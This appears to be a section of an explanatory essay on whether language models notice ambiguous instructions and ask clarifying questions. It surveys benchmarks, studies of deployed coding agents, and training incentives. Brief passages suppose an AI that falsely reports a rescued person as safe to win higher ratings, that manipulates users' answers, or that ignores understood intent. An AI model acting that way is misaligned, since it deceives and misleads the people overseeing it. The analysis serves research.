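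The same foresight makes it easier for a system to pass tests of whether it can detect an ambiguity. The experimenters usually know that there are two features, so they give the network two heads. They also choose features that people can recognise in a picture, and supply unlabelled cases or training levels that separate them. Developers without this foresight could get separating cases by collecting large amounts of unlabelled material from wherever the system will work. That material might happen to include a photo of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. It would not include animatronics that no one has built yet, so the system would have to generate those cases itself, as ReQueST does.

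## Whether language models notice ambiguous instructions and ask

Apart from labels and rewards, most learners in those experiments had little information about people. Soares thought a system with a good enough model of people might need much less help. It might already have the data to work out that people care more about whether a happy-looking figure has a brain than about the breezes nearby. He thought the difficulty would be designing the system to use that knowledge "in exactly the right way".

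Pretrained language models make it possible to test this suggestion because they learn from a vast amount of human writing, including requests, misunderstandings and corrections. A classifier trained only on the tank photographs has just pixels and labels, which don't indicate that an army cares more about tanks than weather. A language model given a description of the same photographs can name both readings and infer which one the army probably meant.

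Instructions can be ambiguous in the same way as training data. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding models, includes a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting the list, and if so in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about less important matters first and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B, the weakest of the three, assumed ascending order and wrote the program.

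A developer can also ask the model directly which differences matter. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model rate how much a request leaves open, from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they did not state, so the model would be guessing. The model has to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option, and must ask the user for clarification if its score reaches a set threshold. The language model thus decides what "plausibly" means in Soares's proposal.

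### Tests that tell the model to ask

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences. Each of the 388 participants had five minutes to convey their views on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 asked yes-or-no questions, asked open questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead, and some of those given the articles topic labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

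The interviews improved the model's predictions on all three topics, although for email addresses only the made-up examples produced a statistically significant gain. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs on every topic, but the study was too small to establish this for the question about bread. For articles, the interviews significantly outperformed labelling, even when a program picked varied examples to label. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph.

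GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs about email addresses than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A system that treats an instruction as a complete and accurate statement of what a person wants will repeat mistakes like this.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for the participants by playing invented people with different backgrounds. It simulated human answers well for articles and email addresses, but not for the ethics of stealing bread. GPT-4 is an old model, but this result suggests that a language model's knowledge of people may be least reliable on moral questions.

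*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to supply the hypotheses for active querying. In a game of 20 Questions about animals, shortened to ten questions, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and proposed five questions. It then worked out the answer to each question for each animal, and a program chose the question with the largest expected information gain. A yes-or-no question that splits the 20 animals evenly yields an expected 1 bit, while one that separates a single animal from the other 19 yields 0.29 bits.

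This method identified the animal more reliably than letting the model choose its own questions. It worked less well when the program weighted the animals by the model's probabilities instead of treating them as equally likely, evidently because those probabilities poorly predicted which animal the other player had in mind. The method also led to more correct programs on 48 programming tasks, where the questions were about what a program should do in particular cases. The advantage shrank with more capable models, which asked better questions unaided.

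Like an ensemble, the method can't expose an assumption that all its candidate solutions share, because no question will separate them on it. It also always asks. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open how a model should recognise an ambiguous request and when it should stop asking. A model's uncertainty doesn't settle this, since the model may be unsure only because a clear task is hard. Both studies therefore show what a model can gain by asking questions, but not how often it would miss a necessary question or ask a needless one.

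### Tests that leave the decision to the model

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error. The researchers had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of real software problems, leaving out important details. A coding agent then had to fix each problem, and a simulated user with the complete report could answer its questions. Requiring the agent to ask questions raised success rates by up to 74% compared with using the shortened reports without asking. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

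They then gave the agents complete and shortened reports at random and let them decide whether to ask. One version of the instructions allowed questions, and another stressed that questions were critical to success.

| Model | Missed, questions allowed | Needless, questions allowed | Missed, questions stressed | Needless, questions stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
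| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

"Missed" is the share of shortened reports where the agent did not ask a question, and "needless" is the share of complete reports where it did. Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything and made Deepseek ask less. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. The shortened reports should have been easy to spot, because they lacked the code excerpts and error messages typical of the originals. But the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored for longer before asking would have been recorded as not asking.

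Newer models also failed to ask about many gaps when the gaps were harder to notice. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps into each of 300 database and software tasks. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" did not define "quick". Many gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the databases, but only 11% when it could not.

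| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap | Tasks passed with full information | Tasks passed when it had to decide whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% |

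The first figure in each cell is for database tasks and the second is for software tasks. The models had three attempts at each task. About half of their questions addressed none of the planted gaps and so counted as irrelevant under this test. The pass rates understate how well the models ask, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of finding each gap would find all four in a typical task only 13% of the time.

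*CONTRA* (2026) likewise reports that methods that let the model decide when to ask often miss necessary questions. Its procedure searches widely for possible questions and filters out the unnecessary ones. With the same language model, it found more of the necessary questions than two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenHands, and better balanced missed questions against needless ones.

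*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 projects based on real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The models could ask a simulated client unlimited questions before starting work, and their instructions required them to clarify critical details. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without asking questions, 49% after asking, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking therefore closed 62% of the gap between having incomplete and full requirements for Luna, and 52% for Flash. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking.

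### What deployed agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions of ordinary work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its Claude models are somewhat calibrated about their own uncertainty.

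A separate sample of 500,000 completed turns, in which a turn is the agent's work between two user messages, gave the most common reasons why the agent stopped:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
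| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Some of the choices between approaches may also have come from ambiguous requests, so ambiguity was probably the reason more than 13% of the time.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. They found that agents rarely asked for clarification. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's work in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's users interrupted only about 5–9% of turns, so an agent could ask more often than that and still ask rarely.

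Neither data set can show how often an agent should have asked. A log records the questions an agent asked, but it reveals a silent assumption only if the user notices and objects. Users may also object because the agent understood the request but wrote faulty code, or because they changed their minds, so an objection does not prove that the agent should have asked. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. Anthropic also relied on Claude's own analysis of the sessions to explain the stops. The people in SWE-chat are early adopters working on public code, so their habits may not be typical.

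Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, came closer to measuring missed opportunities by reading 100 of the SWE-chat sessions. In 56%, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project, so reading more of it could have made a question about them unnecessary.

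### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Even a language model that understands very well what its designers intended might not pursue it. Soares compares this with people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and keep using contraceptives. Christiano raised the same issue in a comment on Arbital's page, asking whether a system would be motivated to use what it knew about its user.

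*SWE-Clar* provides a limited test of whether agents act on what they understand. It also asked each agent to explain what the client wanted, in a separate run so that the questions could not help with the programming. Across the nine models, for 6–8% of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but its program failed to meet it. Programs were still more likely to meet requirements that agents had explained correctly (86–91%) than those they had explained wrongly (34–68%).

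Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts at their own tasks. In 21 of them, the agent ran a check that displayed the violation, but none of its later changes fixed it. This is poor use of evidence and doesn't suggest that the agent had a different goal. These tests reward agents for meeting the client's requirements, so they cannot show what an agent would do if its training had given it a different goal. They support the view that current agents mostly act on what they understand in ordinary programming work, but they give little assurance about a system with a reason to ignore that understanding.

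A system that acts on its information about people may still have an incentive to influence their answers, as Armstrong's examples showed. Soares points out that designers cannot forbid all influence, because every question affects the person who answers it. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested for such an effect by comparing the judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no shift. But GPT-4's task was to learn the participants' preferences over five minutes, and it had no incentive to change them.

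### Whether training discourages questions

Training on ratings could teach a model to guess even when it recognises an ambiguity. Suppose one reading of a request is right 70% of the time, and the first reply scores 1 if it delivers what the user wanted and 0 otherwise. Guessing scores 0.7 on average and asking scores 0, so training will favour guessing. If the score instead depends on the finished task, with a small deduction for each question, asking one question scores almost 1 and is better than guessing whenever the deduction is below 0.3.

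Raters may also fail to notice that an assumption was wrong. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend what it saves on the operator. It reports that the friend is safe in both cases, so an operator who believes the report may rate the second result higher.

The models' behaviour is consistent with this explanation. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents almost never asked unless the prompt encouraged it, and called for training that rewards more than task completion. Trinh and colleagues point out that common benchmarks score an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement the same as one that would have asked. But neither study establishes the cause, because neither compared otherwise identical models trained with and without ratings. Kobalczyk and colleagues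 suggest a different cause, that pretraining text contains relatively few clarifying questions.

There is good evidence that training can also encourage models to ask questions. In *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), fine-tuning more than doubled a model's rate of good questions, to 52%, and the model remained competitive at programming. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking about the planted gaps and avoiding irrelevant questions. Its questions improved, it passed more tasks, and the gains carried over between database and software work. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

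Ratings therefore need not discourage questions if developers reward good ones, but it is hard to tell which questions are good. Trinh and colleagues could tell because people had created the gaps on purpose and recorded the answers. For an ordinary request, a developer has to judge whether the user had an unstated preference, and perhaps only that user knows. Training a model to match average preferences can improve its guesses for most people, but Kobalczyk and colleagues warn that it may fail anyone whose wishes differ from the average.

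### Blind spots that users and models share

Asking works only if the user knows the answer. *RealSWE* (2026) notes that people may leave information out of a request because they don't recognise its value, or because the intended behaviour is unclear to them too. A model trained on human writing may also share what Soares calls people's "anthropocentric blind spots", and therefore not ask.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called TiGanEval around requirements that the user doesn't know about. In their main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so retrying them would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so an agent has to find it in the records. The benchmark contains 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements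 that an agent can work out from the project.

Eight frontier models completed 61–83% of the tasks when the instructions stated all the requirements, but only 3–28% when they stated only what the user knew. A simulated user then described any problem the work had caused, and the model could try again. After four attempts, the models had completed 23–63% of the tasks. They often fixed the reported problem without finding the rule behind it. Writing a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way.

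These results show that agents often miss the same requirements their users overlook, but not always. When prompted to treat the instruction as evidence of what the task required, rather than as a complete specification, agents met 16–34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first attempt. In one task, Kimi-K3 worked out two requirements from the project's records before the user complained about anything. Li, Tamkin and colleagues likewise report that their interviews raised considerations that participants had not anticipated.

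An agent in TiGanEval can find what its user missed because the evidence is in the project, but there may be no such record for a question about human values. The animatronics example is probably no longer a fair test, because public writing about AI now discusses it, and a language model trained on that writing could ask about brains without any special method for detecting ambiguity. It would be harder for a model to raise considerations that nobody has written about. These are also harder to test, since researchers cannot plant a gap that they have not noticed themselves.
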